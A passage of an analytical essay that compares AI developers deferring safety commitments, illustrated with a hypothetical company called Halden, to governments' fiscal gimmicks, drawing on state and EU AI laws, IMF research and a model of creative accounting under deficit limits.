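# How AI developers can defer safety work while appearing to meet their commitments

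## Safety commitments and when they fall due

The companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test each new model for severe dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, and to put protections in place before outsiders can use it. Parts of those promises have since become law in California and New York, and the European Union has rules of its own. Most of these commitments fall due on the day a model is released. A company can sometimes postpone work it hasn't finished by then, or leave it to the businesses that use the model, and still appear to have met the commitment.

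A hypothetical company, Halden, illustrates the general case. It releases a new model on 3 March, as scheduled, and publishes a 120-page report the same morning. The report states that the model is good enough at biology to require extra protections under Halden's own rules, and that Halden followed those rules. But it lists three of the required protections near the back, under "next steps", and promises them "in the coming weeks". These are a filter for dangerous biology questions in languages other than English, monitoring of business customers' accounts, and identity checks for anyone who wants the filter switched off.

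Halden is the developer, the company that trained the model and decides when others may use it. A deployer is an organization that builds a developer's model into its own product or work, such as a software firm that puts Halden's model in a tool for hospital laboratories. Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. Use by Halden's own staff, which may have begun long before 3 March, is internal use.

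Halden's rules are its safety framework, the published document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for, what results count as dangerous and what it will do in response. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter, a monitoring system or a limit on who gets access. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

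The 120-page report is a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card.

### What is due, and when

Four texts set the main dates. The oldest contains the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more companies have joined since. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

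California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It covers developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the definitions and penalties, and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the timing rules.

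New York's counterpart, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, will take effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, as John Bailey notes in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

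The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as working-group chairs in its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it in the EU's AI Act bind companies whether or not they follow it. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office receives companies' reports.

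| Text | Before release | At release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Assess the risks. No release if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's own thresholds | No dated document | Public account of how the company carries out the commitments, with no date. Public reasons for any change of approach |
| SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers) | Transparency report, before or concurrently with deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Justification within 30 days of a material framework change. Summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Incident reports within 15 days |
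| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement on file with the state | As SB 53 | As SB 53, except that the state must agree to any other internal-use schedule. Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU Code (optional route to showing compliance) | Framework approved two weeks ahead. Full risk assessment, with risks judged acceptable | Model report to the AI Office, or up to 15 business days later on conditions | New assessment and report before a deliberate change of the model reaches the market. For the most capable models, a new report at least every six months, with exceptions |

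The table includes both documents and safety work, but almost all of SB 53's dates are for documents. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, with items such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Section 22757.12 names no particular safeguard and sets no date by which one must be working. That obligation comes from the framework, which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish. Suppose Halden is a large developer. If its framework requires the three safeguards before release, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a release without them. If the framework leaves the date open, the statute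 does not supply one.

The list of required contents for the California report covers steps the developer has taken but not steps it still has to take, so Halden's "next steps" page discloses more than the list requires. The main legal risk for a developer that left out such a page would come from a separate rule, which bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with its framework. That rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

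Two other due dates depend on the developer's choices. A modified model needs a new report only if the modification is substantial, and the developer's framework describes how it decides that. The developer must also send summaries of internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. In New York, the developer can only request another schedule, and the state office has to agree to it. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records law, so outsiders cannot check whether one is late.

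Read literally, the 30-day rule on framework changes also lets a large developer relax a requirement, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish the new text with its justification up to a month after the change. The release-day report would still have to summarise the assessments that the developer made under its framework. This is weak protection, since it relies on a careful reader noticing that the summary doesn't match the version then online.

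The two state laws are otherwise similar. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats their required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's maximum penalty also rises to $3 million for a repeat violation. New York adds a disclosure statement, but it covers ownership and contact details, so it doesn't require developers to do safety work any sooner.

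The EU Code differs from both because it sets a deadline for the safety work itself. A company that signs it must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but it must justify them and leave a safety margin, for example in case tests fail to reveal everything the model can do. If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses again. To justify its "next steps" page under these rules, Halden would have to show that the risk was acceptable on 3 March without the three missing safeguards.

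The Code allows a company to delay its report, but not the assessment or the safeguards. The company may submit the report up to 15 business days after the due date if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the company's reasons for going ahead and any news that changes the wider risk picture. It can leave out the test results, the description of the safeguards and their limits, and the reports from outside evaluators. For about three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have Halden's conclusion without most of the evidence for it, while the model is already on sale.

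After a model's release, the Code sets different deadlines for changes the company makes and for outside events. If Halden upgrades the model, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before the upgrade reaches customers, although it again has 15 days to hand over the report. If an outside event triggers the update, such as a serious incident or a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time". The six-monthly report for a company's most capable models also has exceptions. Halden could skip it if the model's abilities had not changed, or if it was going to put a more capable model on the market within a month.

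The Code also gives a developer less room to argue that an update falls outside its duties. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes Commission guidance that everything a developer builds on the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) belongs to one model with one continuous lifecycle, both before and after the model reaches the market. The developer must assess the model throughout that lifecycle.

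In the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The only firm deadline was for publishing a framework, which was due at the summit in France in February 2025. The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions for commercially sensitive information, but they set no deadline for doing so. A company could therefore assess a model before release, as promised, and describe the assessment six months later without contradicting anything it signed.

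METR found provisions on when or how often to test in nine of the twelve frameworks. The other three, from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, had none.

### What counts as deferral

A safety commitment is a public promise or legal duty to do specified safety work on a model, usually by a specified point. Deferral means moving that work to a later date or to another party. Halden deferred three safeguards to later dates. If it had told the hospital-software firm to monitor its own users' accounts, it would have deferred that work to a deployer. Governments with a deficit limit sometimes do something similar, such as delaying a payment until the next budget year, which economists call a fiscal gimmick.

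Three other things look similar, and it helps to keep them apart.

Anyone can see an open breach by comparing the commitment with the facts. For example, a large developer that releases a frontier model in California without a transparency report has broken the law. Deferral is harder to see because the developer publishes the report on time and refers to its framework, but lists the unfinished work as a plan. Whether a deferral is also a breach often depends on the developer's own wording. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards before deployment for any model that crosses its High threshold, which leaves little doubt about when they are due. The sentence METR quotes from Amazon's framework commits the development team to "apply appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, but gives no date. Other passages may settle the timing, since METR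 lists Amazon among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release. Halden is in breach if its framework is worded like OpenAI's, however its system card describes the delay, but it could argue otherwise if the wording is like Amazon's sentence.

A developer that announces a change of policy removes the requirement in public. Halden, for example, might conclude that identity checks do little good, delete them from its framework and explain why. People can object to the decision, but they know about it, and no promised work is left undone. All four texts expect developers to change their frameworks and to explain the changes: with public reasons under the Seoul commitments, a published justification in the two states, and under the EU Code a changelog that reaches the AI Office within five business days of the new version's approval. A policy change is harder to distinguish from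 hidden deferral when it comes shortly before a release that would have triggered the old rule and the danger behind the rule is still there. The developer has then arguably deferred the work out of public view. In such a case, how visible the change was and how close it came to the release matter more than what the developer calls it.

The last lookalike is a justified staged rollout, in which access widens only as the safeguards for each new group of users come into operation. The EU Code counts this as a safeguard in its own right. Its examples include limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually in the light of monitoring. Halden could have released its model on 3 March to English-speaking individuals only, with the filter permanently on, and let in business customers once it could monitor their accounts. The missing safeguards would then have been against people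 who did not yet have the model, whereas in the original story those people had it from the first morning. The right test seems to be whether the people a missing safeguard is meant to protect against already have access. This is not always easy to judge from outside, since a company can call almost any release a first stage. The claim is easier to believe if the company sets a date or a condition for the next stage in writing before the first one begins.

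Calling safety work deferred is a claim about where the work went, whatever the motive for moving it. Halden's engineers may have found the gap in the language filter a week before launch and judged, perhaps correctly, that the risk of a few weeks' delay was small. Some monitoring is hard to tune without real traffic, and a deployer may know its own users far better than the developer does. Regulators sometimes have to judge good faith, as the AI Office must before it accepts a late report, but establishing what work remains and who now has to do it doesn't require that judgment.

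A developer can defer safety work in four ways. It can keep a model outside the commitment, for example by treating a new version as a minor update or by using the model internally without releasing it. It can release the model on time and promise the safeguards for later, as Halden did. It can narrow or rewrite a requirement before it applies to a particular model. Or it can pass the work to deployers and users through contract terms, usage guides and optional safety tools that they have to switch on themselves.

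## How governments make a deficit look smaller

A government's deficit is the amount by which its spending in a year exceeds its revenue. Its debt is what it has borrowed and not yet repaid. Neither definition specifies when a payment counts, and much creative accounting depends on that ambiguity.

Under cash accounting, a government counts spending when it pays the money out and revenue when the money arrives. *Measuring the Deficit*, an explainer on the US federal budget, compares this to keeping a checkbook. Under accrual accounting, a cost counts when the government incurs it. If a soldier earns pension benefits this year that the government will pay in 2055, the cost goes into this year's accrual deficit but not its cash deficit. A primer by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives military pensions and retirees' health care as examples of costs incurred today that fall due years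 later. Budgets often mix the two methods. The US deficit is mostly a cash figure, but the budget records federal lending programs on an accrual basis.

A government can appear to owe much less when the measure of its debt leaves out some liabilities. *Damned lies and government accounts* (Ball, 2012) reports that the United Kingdom's gross debt in 2009/10 was 68% of GDP, while its total liabilities, which include pension promises to public employees, were about 170%. Ball, who then ran the International Federation of Accountants, argued that cash figures encourage politicians to offer staff pensions instead of pay, because a pension requires no cash in the year they promise it.

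Fiscal gimmicks improve a government's reported finances without improving its real ones. Some of the practices people call gimmicks in US states break no accounting standard or budget rule (Norcross, 2010, *Fiscal Evasion in State Budgeting*), and sometimes the rule itself hides the cost.

### Five kinds of device

In March 2012, during the euro debt crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Accounting Devices and Fiscal Illusions*, a staff note by Timothy Irwin on how governments meet fiscal targets without really improving their finances. Irwin (2012) sorts the methods into hidden borrowing, disinvestment, deferred spending, foregone investment and disappearing government. Four of the five either raise revenue or cut spending now but lead to higher spending or lower revenue later, going by the definitions in *IMF Warns of Fiscal Gimmickry*, a summary by the Committee for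 a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a US watchdog group.

| | More spending later | Less revenue later |
|---|---|---|
| **More revenue now** | Hidden borrowing | Disinvestment |
| **Less spending now** | Deferred spending | Foregone investment |

Arizona's sale of state buildings in 2010 was hidden borrowing, because the state leased the same buildings back and took on years of rent. Greece's sale of its future lottery proceeds was disinvestment, because it gave up the income for a lump sum. In the 1980s, the United States deferred spending simply by paying its troops one day late (Martin, 2012, *What to look for in Budget 2012. Pain, deception*). One example of foregone investment is letting a private company build a road and keep the tolls.

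In disappearing government, a government moves spending or debt to a body that its accounts do not cover. Greece treated state-owned bus and railway companies as if they belonged to someone else. Martin, an Australian newspaper columnist, considered Australia's national broadband network another example. A wholly government-owned company was to spend A$36 billion on it over ten years, mostly outside the budget, and was borrowing at much higher interest rates than the government could get.

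The boundaries between the categories are sometimes unclear. CRFB counts postponed road maintenance as deferred spending, while Martin counts decaying roads and run-down hospitals as foregone investment. CRFB's classification seems better where neglect leads mainly to a larger repair bill.

### A pension scheme, a road and a late payment

France used the pension device in 1997. That year's deficit figures would help decide which countries could adopt the euro, and the limit was 3% of GDP. France Telecom, then a public company, had pension liabilities of about €24 billion for 150,000 working civil servants and 70,000 pensioners. The company paid the state €5.7 billion to take over the liabilities, according to Paul and Schalck's *Transfers to the government of public corporation pension liabilities*.

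The national accounts recorded the €5.7 billion as government revenue, which cut that year's deficit by about 0.5% of GDP. In exchange, the state took on decades of pension payments, but the European accounting rules of the time left that obligation out of the accounts. France had asked Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to approve this treatment in advance, and Eurostat had agreed, as The Irish Times' *EU approves French action* reported.

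Eurostat defended the rule by arguing that future pension payments would roughly cancel out the immediate gain. But if the transfer leaves the state no better off, it shouldn't reduce the deficit. Many statisticians made this objection, including some at Eurostat and the European Central Bank, and the committee that advised Eurostat backed the rule only by small majorities in 1997 and 2003.

The rule allowed even more in 2005, when France took over the pension scheme of its electricity and gas companies. The accounts included the companies' whole lump sum at once, although 60% of it was to arrive in installments up to 2020. The difference between the amount recorded and the cash received appears in the debt figures as a stock-flow adjustment.

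Paul and Schalck, who worked at the Bank of France, also give the government's case, which was that France was opening its telecom and energy markets to competition and the old pension obligations would have crippled the companies. Their stress tests of the 2005 transfer found only limited risk to the budget. They also say it was no coincidence that the two main transactions fell in years when the deficit threatened to exceed 3%. The government may have had both motives. In 2007 the state took on €97 billion of the railway company's pension liabilities and received no lump sum. That transfer did not reduce the year's deficit, so the wish to reform the pension schemes was probably real.

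Like the French pension transfers, a public-private partnership makes the current deficit look smaller, but it does so by delaying recorded spending. Suppose a road costs €100 million. If the transport ministry builds it, the €100 million is added to the deficit during construction. In a partnership, a company borrows the money and builds the road, and the ministry contracts to pay it €8 million a year for 25 years.

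If the accounts treat the road as the company's property, construction adds nothing to the deficit. The ministry owes €200 million in total, to be paid under later governments that had no say in the contract, but the accounts record each payment only when it falls due. If the ministry had borrowed €100 million itself at 4%, it would have paid about €6.4 million a year over the same period. The extra €1.6 million a year may be a fair price if the company bears the risk of cost overruns or maintains the road more cheaply, but the ministry may be paying it mostly to keep the road out of this year's deficit.

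Irwin cites Portugal as a country that used partnerships to defer recognizing investment spending. Where drivers pay tolls to the company, the government loses the toll income, so CRFB lists such deals under foregone investment. Some contracts also contain an obligation that is even harder to find. According to Martin, unpublished side deals on toll roads in New South Wales required future governments to compensate the roads' operators if too few drivers used them.

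The simplest method is to delay a payment. Suppose a supplier delivers computers to a ministry in December, and the ministry pays in January. The old year's cash accounts show neither the spending nor the unpaid bill (an account payable), though the ministry has the computers and owes the full price. Norcross lists delayed payments to vendors and delayed tax refunds among the common tactics of US states.

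Governments can also bring spending forward. In 2012, Australia's government was aiming for a surplus in the financial year that began in July. It paid families and pensioners much of their compensation for a new carbon tax in May and June, before the tax took effect, so the cost fell in a year for which it had promised no surplus. Martin thought this was mostly harmless, and much less harmful to the economy than real cuts.

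### What the devices have in common

Ordinary borrowing doesn't reduce a deficit. A government that borrows €10 billion has €10 billion more in the bank and owes €10 billion more, and the accounts recognize both changes. An accounting device makes the deficit look smaller because the accounts recognize only the change that improves it. This is the central idea of *Some Algebra of Fiscal Transparency* (Irwin, 2012), which analyzes such devices as transactions in assets or liabilities that the accounts do not recognize.

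The reasoning takes only a few symbols. Let N be the government's true net worth, meaning the value of everything it owns or will receive minus everything it owes or will pay. Let R be the part of N that a given accounting system recognizes, and U the part it does not. Then:

N = R + U

The reported deficit is the amount by which R falls over the year. If the government exchanges one thing for another at a fair price, N stays the same, so R can rise only if U falls by the same amount:

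change in R = −(change in U)

If the government accepts a bad price, N falls too, and U drops by more than R rises.

Suppose a country has a deficit of €30 billion and a legal limit of €20 billion. In December its finance ministry delays paying €4 billion of suppliers' bills until January. It also takes over a company's pension scheme, which brings in €8 billion in cash, but the pensions will cost €10 billion in today's money. For simplicity, the deficit before these steps is the same under both accounting methods.

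| € billion | Cash accounting | Full accrual accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit before the two steps | 30 | 30 |
| Holding back suppliers' bills | −4 | 0 |
| Taking over the pension scheme | −8 | +2 |
| Reported deficit | 18 | 32 |

On a cash basis, the country meets its limit with €2 billion to spare. Under full accrual accounting, the timing of the ministry's payments doesn't affect the deficit, because the goods arrived in December and the ministry owes the money whenever it pays. Accrual accounting also counts both halves of the pension deal, the €8 billion received and the €10 billion owed, so the takeover adds €2 billion to the deficit.

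Suppose the country's underlying deficit is still €30 billion the following year. The ministry must also pay the €4 billion of old bills and, say, €0.5 billion in pensions, so its cash deficit before any new devices is €34.5 billion. To report €18 billion again, it would need devices worth €16.5 billion, up from €12 billion the first time. Holding back another €4 billion of bills would only offset the ones it has just paid.

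If the country used a method between these two, recognizing unpaid bills but not pension promises, its reported deficit would be €22 billion. A ministry under those rules would gain nothing by paying suppliers late, but it would still have a good reason to look for another pension scheme. The devices that work under each accounting system depend on what the system leaves out. Irwin argues that moving from cash to modified accrual and then to full accrual reveals more of them at each step. Only accounts that treated every future cash flow as an asset or a liability would reveal them all. Even full accrual accounts don't normally count next year's taxes as an asset, so a government can still make its deficit look smaller by selling future tax revenues for cash, as Belgium has done.

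Broader accounts also rely more on estimates. The €10 billion pension cost in the example depends on a discount rate, the interest rate used to convert future payments into today's money. If the pensions fall due in 25 years on average, raising that rate from 2% to 3% reduces the cost to about €7.8 billion, and the takeover turns from a loss into a small gain. *Defining the Government's Debt and Deficit* (2016), an IMF paper, notes that narrow measures encourage governments to use items outside the balance sheet, while broad ones are easier to distort by mismeasuring the items on it. The paper recommends publishing several measures and showing how they relate, since a device that improves one measure will often show up in another.

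Governments have closed some of these gaps. *Dispelling Fiscal Illusions* (Irwin, 2016) examined the accounts, statistics and long-term projections of 28 advanced economies since 2003. Their governments had made good progress in recognizing unpaid bills and simple financial assets, but much less in recognizing civil-service pensions. This roughly matches the intermediate system in the example, which still omits the larger obligation. Elsewhere, many governments still do not produce full financial statements, according to *How Accountants Can Help Save Public Finances* (Ball, Crompton and Detter, 2024).

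### Safety counterparts

Several of these devices resemble ways of deferring safety work. The last column of the table returns to Halden, the hypothetical developer with three unfinished safeguards.

| Fiscal device | What the accounts omit | Safety counterpart | How it could look at Halden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers after the year ends | The unpaid bill | Work delayed | The filter for other languages arrives weeks after release |
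| Using a partnership or an off-budget company to build a road | Future payments, or the company's debt | Work moved to another body | A hospital-software firm has to monitor its own users |
| Postponing road maintenance | A larger repair bill | Upkeep skipped | Halden stops retesting its filter as users find ways around it |
| Taking over a pension scheme for cash | The pensions | A future cost left unrecorded | Halden earns money from the release but reports no estimate of the years of monitoring it will need |

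The first row is the closest match. In both cases someone has promised a specific thing, the date has passed, and a report from that date can look fine. The pension row is a looser match because Halden's customers are paying for the model, not for Halden to take over an obligation. Disinvestment has no obvious counterpart. The nearest may be publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), since the developer then gives up most of its ability to add safeguards later, but this doesn't make a commitment look met.

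Irwin's central idea applies to AI safety better than some of the individual devices do. Like a government's accounts, a safety report includes some things and omits others. California's transparency report, for example, need not list unfinished work, which makes it rather like a set of cash accounts. If the fiscal pattern holds, developers under pressure will tend to move work into categories that the required documents omit, and a new reporting rule will shift some of that work elsewhere rather than end the practice. Nobody has yet tested this on AI developers. The accrual remedy would be to record deferred safety work as a liability, but the differences between money and safety matter more here.

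The finance ministry's late bills and pension promises are very different things, but both can be expressed in euros, so an accountant can add them up and compare the total with a limit. Halden's missing language filter and missing identity checks can't be added up this way because they have no common unit. Engineers' hours measure the work needed to build a safeguard, but they are a poor guide to how much danger it removes. A filter that takes two weeks to finish may remove more danger than a monitoring system that takes six months. Likewise, three unfinished safeguards at one company are not necessarily worse than one at another.

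The equation also fails for deferred safety work, because the gain from putting the work off need not equal the later loss. In a fair exchange of money, a government's immediate gain on its books equals its loss off them. Safety work that a developer puts off can become cheaper, or unnecessary if a better safeguard replaces it, but it can also become far more expensive.

The most serious difference is that doing safety work late may not undo the harm caused by the delay. The computer supplier gets the full price in January, and interest can make up for the wait. But a filter that Halden switches on six weeks after release protects people only from then on. If someone used the model in the second week to work out how to make a pathogen more dangerous, they still have the answer after the filter is on. The supplier also knows about the unpaid invoice and can sue the ministry, whereas the people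 the filter was meant to protect usually won't know it was missing.

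## Why a limit on a reported figure encourages hidden deferral

A finance ministry about to exceed its deficit limit can cut spending or raise taxes, which voters dislike, or it can break the limit openly and accept criticism and perhaps a fine. Hiding the excess with an accounting device becomes attractive when both options are worse than the risk of getting caught. How much a government hides should therefore depend on the rule and on who is checking. Economists have modelled this choice and tested the model on European budgets.

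Most of this work starts from a model in *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2000), an IMF working paper. In the model, a fiscal rule limits a measured figure, which the government can move away from the true figure through creative accounting. The chance of detection depends on how much the government hides and how transparent its budget is. The main result is that the same penalty for breaking a limit produces more real adjustment where the budget is more transparent (quoted in full in *Moral Hazard in an Economic Union*, Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2012). Where the budget is opaque, more of the adjustment happens only on paper.

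### How a government divides its overrun

Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, reduced the argument to three costs. Suppose a government wants to borrow an amount Δ* this year, given the state of the economy, and the rule allows a reported deficit of at most L. The government chooses a reported deficit D and an amount S that it borrows outside the deficit, so its true borrowing is D + S. Leaving fixed costs aside for the moment, it picks D and S to make this sum as small as possible:

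α(D + S − Δ*)² + β(D − L)² + γS²

The α term is the government's loss from borrowing less than it wants, for example through unpopular spending cuts. The β term is its loss from openly exceeding the limit, and applies only when D is above L. The γ term is the damage to its reputation from hiding borrowing. Because each term is squared, a small deviation does little harm and each further step does more than the last, so the government borrows somewhat less than it wants, exceeds the limit somewhat and hides some borrowing.

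Take D as given and ask how much the government will hide. Hiding slightly more brings its true borrowing closer to what it wants, which saves 2α(Δ* − D − S) per unit, but it also adds 2γS per unit in reputational cost. The government stops when the saving equals the added cost:

α(Δ* − D − S) = γS

which rearranges to

S = α(Δ* − D) / (α + γ)

The same reasoning applies to the reported deficit. Raising D slightly brings the same saving and costs 2β(D − L) per unit, so at the government's best choice

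α(Δ* − D − S) = β(D − L) = γS

The overrun, Δ* − L, is the borrowing the government wants beyond the limit. The government gives up some of this, reports some and hides the rest, in the ratio 1/α to 1/β to 1/γ, so the option with the smallest coefficient gets the largest share.

Suppose the limit is 3% of GDP and the government wants to borrow 5%, with α = 1, β = 4 and γ = 1. The 2 points above the limit are split in the proportions 1 to ¼ to 1, so the government gives up 0.89 points of borrowing, visibly exceeds the limit by 0.22 points and hides 0.89 points. Each row below the starting case changes one number.

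| Case | Reported deficit (D) | Hidden (S) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.22 | 0.89 | 4.11 |
| Harsher penalty for visible excess (β = 16) | 3.06 | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Hiding costs more (γ = 4) | 3.33 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| Lower limit (L = 2) | 2.33 | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| Recession, so cuts hurt more (α = 4) | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| Hiding costs nothing (γ = 0) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Making the penalty four times as harsh lowers the reported deficit by 0.16 points, but half of that reduction is borrowing that the government now hides. Even an infinitely harsh penalty would leave one point hidden and a true total of 4. Making hiding four times as costly works much better, cutting the true total by 0.44 points. The reported deficit then rises slightly because the government reports some of what it used to hide, so someone who watched only the reported figure would conclude that the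 reform had failed.

Lowering the limit to 2% reduces true borrowing by as much as making hiding more costly does, but leaves four times as much borrowing hidden. Von Hagen and Wolff conclude from Milesi-Ferretti's analysis that a well-designed rule is likely to be stricter when creative accounting is possible than when it isn't. In the example, the stricter limit does reduce total borrowing, but about a third of what remains, 1.33 points out of 3.67, is now somewhere the government's own parliament may not think to look.

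The full version adds a fixed penalty for any visible excess and another for any hiding, however small. The sum in the starting case is 1.78. If the fixed penalty for a visible excess were more than 0.22, the government would do better to report exactly 3% and hide a full point. A rule that people treat as pass or fail therefore tends to produce reports of full compliance that conceal an excess. A fixed penalty for hiding has the opposite effect. Above about 1.42, it would stop the government from hiding anything, and the government would report its true deficit of 3.4%.

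Von Hagen and Wolff also mention a probability that the hiding becomes public, but it doesn't appear in their solution. The simplest way to include it is to treat γ as the reputational damage multiplied by that probability, so better detection raises γ.

A limit may work better if it covers total liabilities. A later paper, *Present-biased Government, Creative Accounting and a Pitfall in Balanced Budget Rules* (De Castro-Valderrama, 2021), compares a balanced-budget rule with a debt rule for a government that puts too much weight on the present. The balanced-budget rule could fail once the government used creative accounting, but the debt rule worked because it applied to total public liabilities. The equivalent in the small model would be a limit on D + S. Moving borrowing between D and S would then gain nothing, but somebody would have to measure S.

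Milesi-Ferretti found that more transparency is not always better. In a recession, tax revenue falls and spending on benefits rises, so the deficit grows automatically and cushions the economy. A rigid limit that a government cannot evade would force it to cut spending at the worst time. According to von Hagen and Wolff's summary, extra transparency helps when a budget is very opaque, because governments with opaque budgets let them swing too much, but beyond some point it does more harm than good. This is an objection to rigid limits rather than to transparency, because a rule with an open exception for recessions would give a government the same room without requiring it to hide anything.

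### The same choice with unfinished safety work

Suppose Halden wants to release its model on schedule with two months of safety work unfinished, but its framework allows no unfinished work. The overrun is again 2, now measured in months of work. D is the unfinished work that Halden reports as a breach. S is the unfinished work that it puts where nobody will count it as a breach, such as on a "next steps" page or in a deployer's contract. Work can be public and still belong to S, as long as it is left out of the judgment about whether Halden met its commitment.

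With the weights of the starting case, Halden would finish about 0.9 months of the work before release, admit to deferring 0.2 and secretly defer 0.9. But safety commitments are usually pass or fail, and admitting to even one missing safeguard may bring a penalty and bad headlines. If any admission carried a fixed penalty of this kind, Halden would admit to nothing, finish one month of the work and secretly defer the other.

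Here α is how much a developer loses by delaying the release until the work is done. It will be high when a rival is about to launch, and the recession row of the table shows that a high α leads to more deferral, most of it hidden. A larger fine for releasing a model without a promised safeguard raises β. A rule that system cards must list every unfinished safeguard raises γ, as would an auditor who can see the work. If the model applies to AI developers, a legislature that only increases the fine will mostly lead them to hide deferral rather than reduce it.

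For safety work, γ may often be close to zero. A government that disguises a subsidy breaks an accounting rule and can be caught, but a developer whose framework sets no date for a safeguard has nothing to disguise. The last row of the table then applies, and the developer reports a flawless figure while postponing all the work it wanted to postpone.

The result can hold even when decision-makers act in good faith, because Δ* is whatever they think best and the result depends only on their caring about delay, penalties and reputation at once. But nobody has estimated α, β or γ for an AI developer, so only the directions of the effects carry over, and the sizes in the table apply only to the example.

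### What the debt figures give away

Hidden borrowing usually leaves a trace, because a government still has to raise the money. If it reports a deficit of €2 billion and its debt rises by €4 billion, something outside the deficit added the other €2 billion. Economists call this difference the stock-flow adjustment:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − reported deficit

Many adjustments have innocent causes. Suppose a government covers €90 of its deficit by selling a bond that repays €110 after four years. European statistics count debt at face value, so debt rises by €110 and the adjustment is +€20. The bond then accrues €5 of interest each year, which adds to the deficit but not to the debt, so the adjustment is −€5 a year and the total returns to zero after four years. Other timing differences usually cancel out in the same way.

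According to Von Hagen and Wolff, adjustments can stay positive year after year when governments put money into public companies or buy financial assets. Across the 15 countries then in the EU, the adjustment averaged 1.56% of GDP a year between 1981 and 2003, about half the deficit limit.

Their test compares the years before and after the Stability and Growth Pact, which they treat as binding from 1998. The Pact capped deficits at 3% of GDP and debt at 60%, but politicians and journalists watched the deficit far more closely. If governments were moving borrowing out of the deficit, larger adjustments should have gone with smaller deficits from 1998 on, but not before. The correlation between them was close to zero (−0.03) in 1980–1997 and −0.53 in 1998–2003.

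A simple correlation could reflect lasting differences between countries or the persistence of debt from year to year, so von Hagen and Wolff used a regression that controls for both. After the rules took effect, each additional percentage point of adjustment was associated with a deficit about 0.25 points lower. The result held when they excluded Greece, whose figures were unreliable, and when they excluded Germany and France, which the EU would have found hard to punish.

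Two further results fit the model closely. In years with a deficit, the pattern appeared among governments whose debt was expected to grow by more than 3% of GDP, for which the limit was a real obstacle. Among these governments, another point of adjustment went with a deficit about 0.62 points lower. The other governments showed no clear pattern. The link was strongest for the part of the deficit that comes from the business cycle, where deficits and adjustments moved in opposite directions almost one for one. This matches the recession row, although the sample contains only six years under the new rules.

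Finland had the largest gap. Its debt in 2003 was 64 percentage points of GDP higher than its past deficits implied, compared with 43 points for Greece. Finland had been running surpluses large enough to repay all its debt with money left over. It bought financial assets instead, many for its public pension funds, so it still had the debt but also held investments to set against it. Similarly, a household that puts spare income into shares instead of paying down its mortgage doesn't reduce its debt, but it isn't hiding anything either.

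Finland's gap wasn't all savings, since an adjustment of 12% of GDP in 1992 came from a banking crisis. But Finland still shows why ranking countries by the size of the gap can mislead. Surpluses that go into assets also produce the pattern von Hagen and Wolff were looking for, a low deficit alongside a high adjustment. When they repeated the regression without Finland and Sweden, and then without Luxembourg as well, the effect became somewhat larger.

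### Elections, opaque budgets and the Lisbon metro

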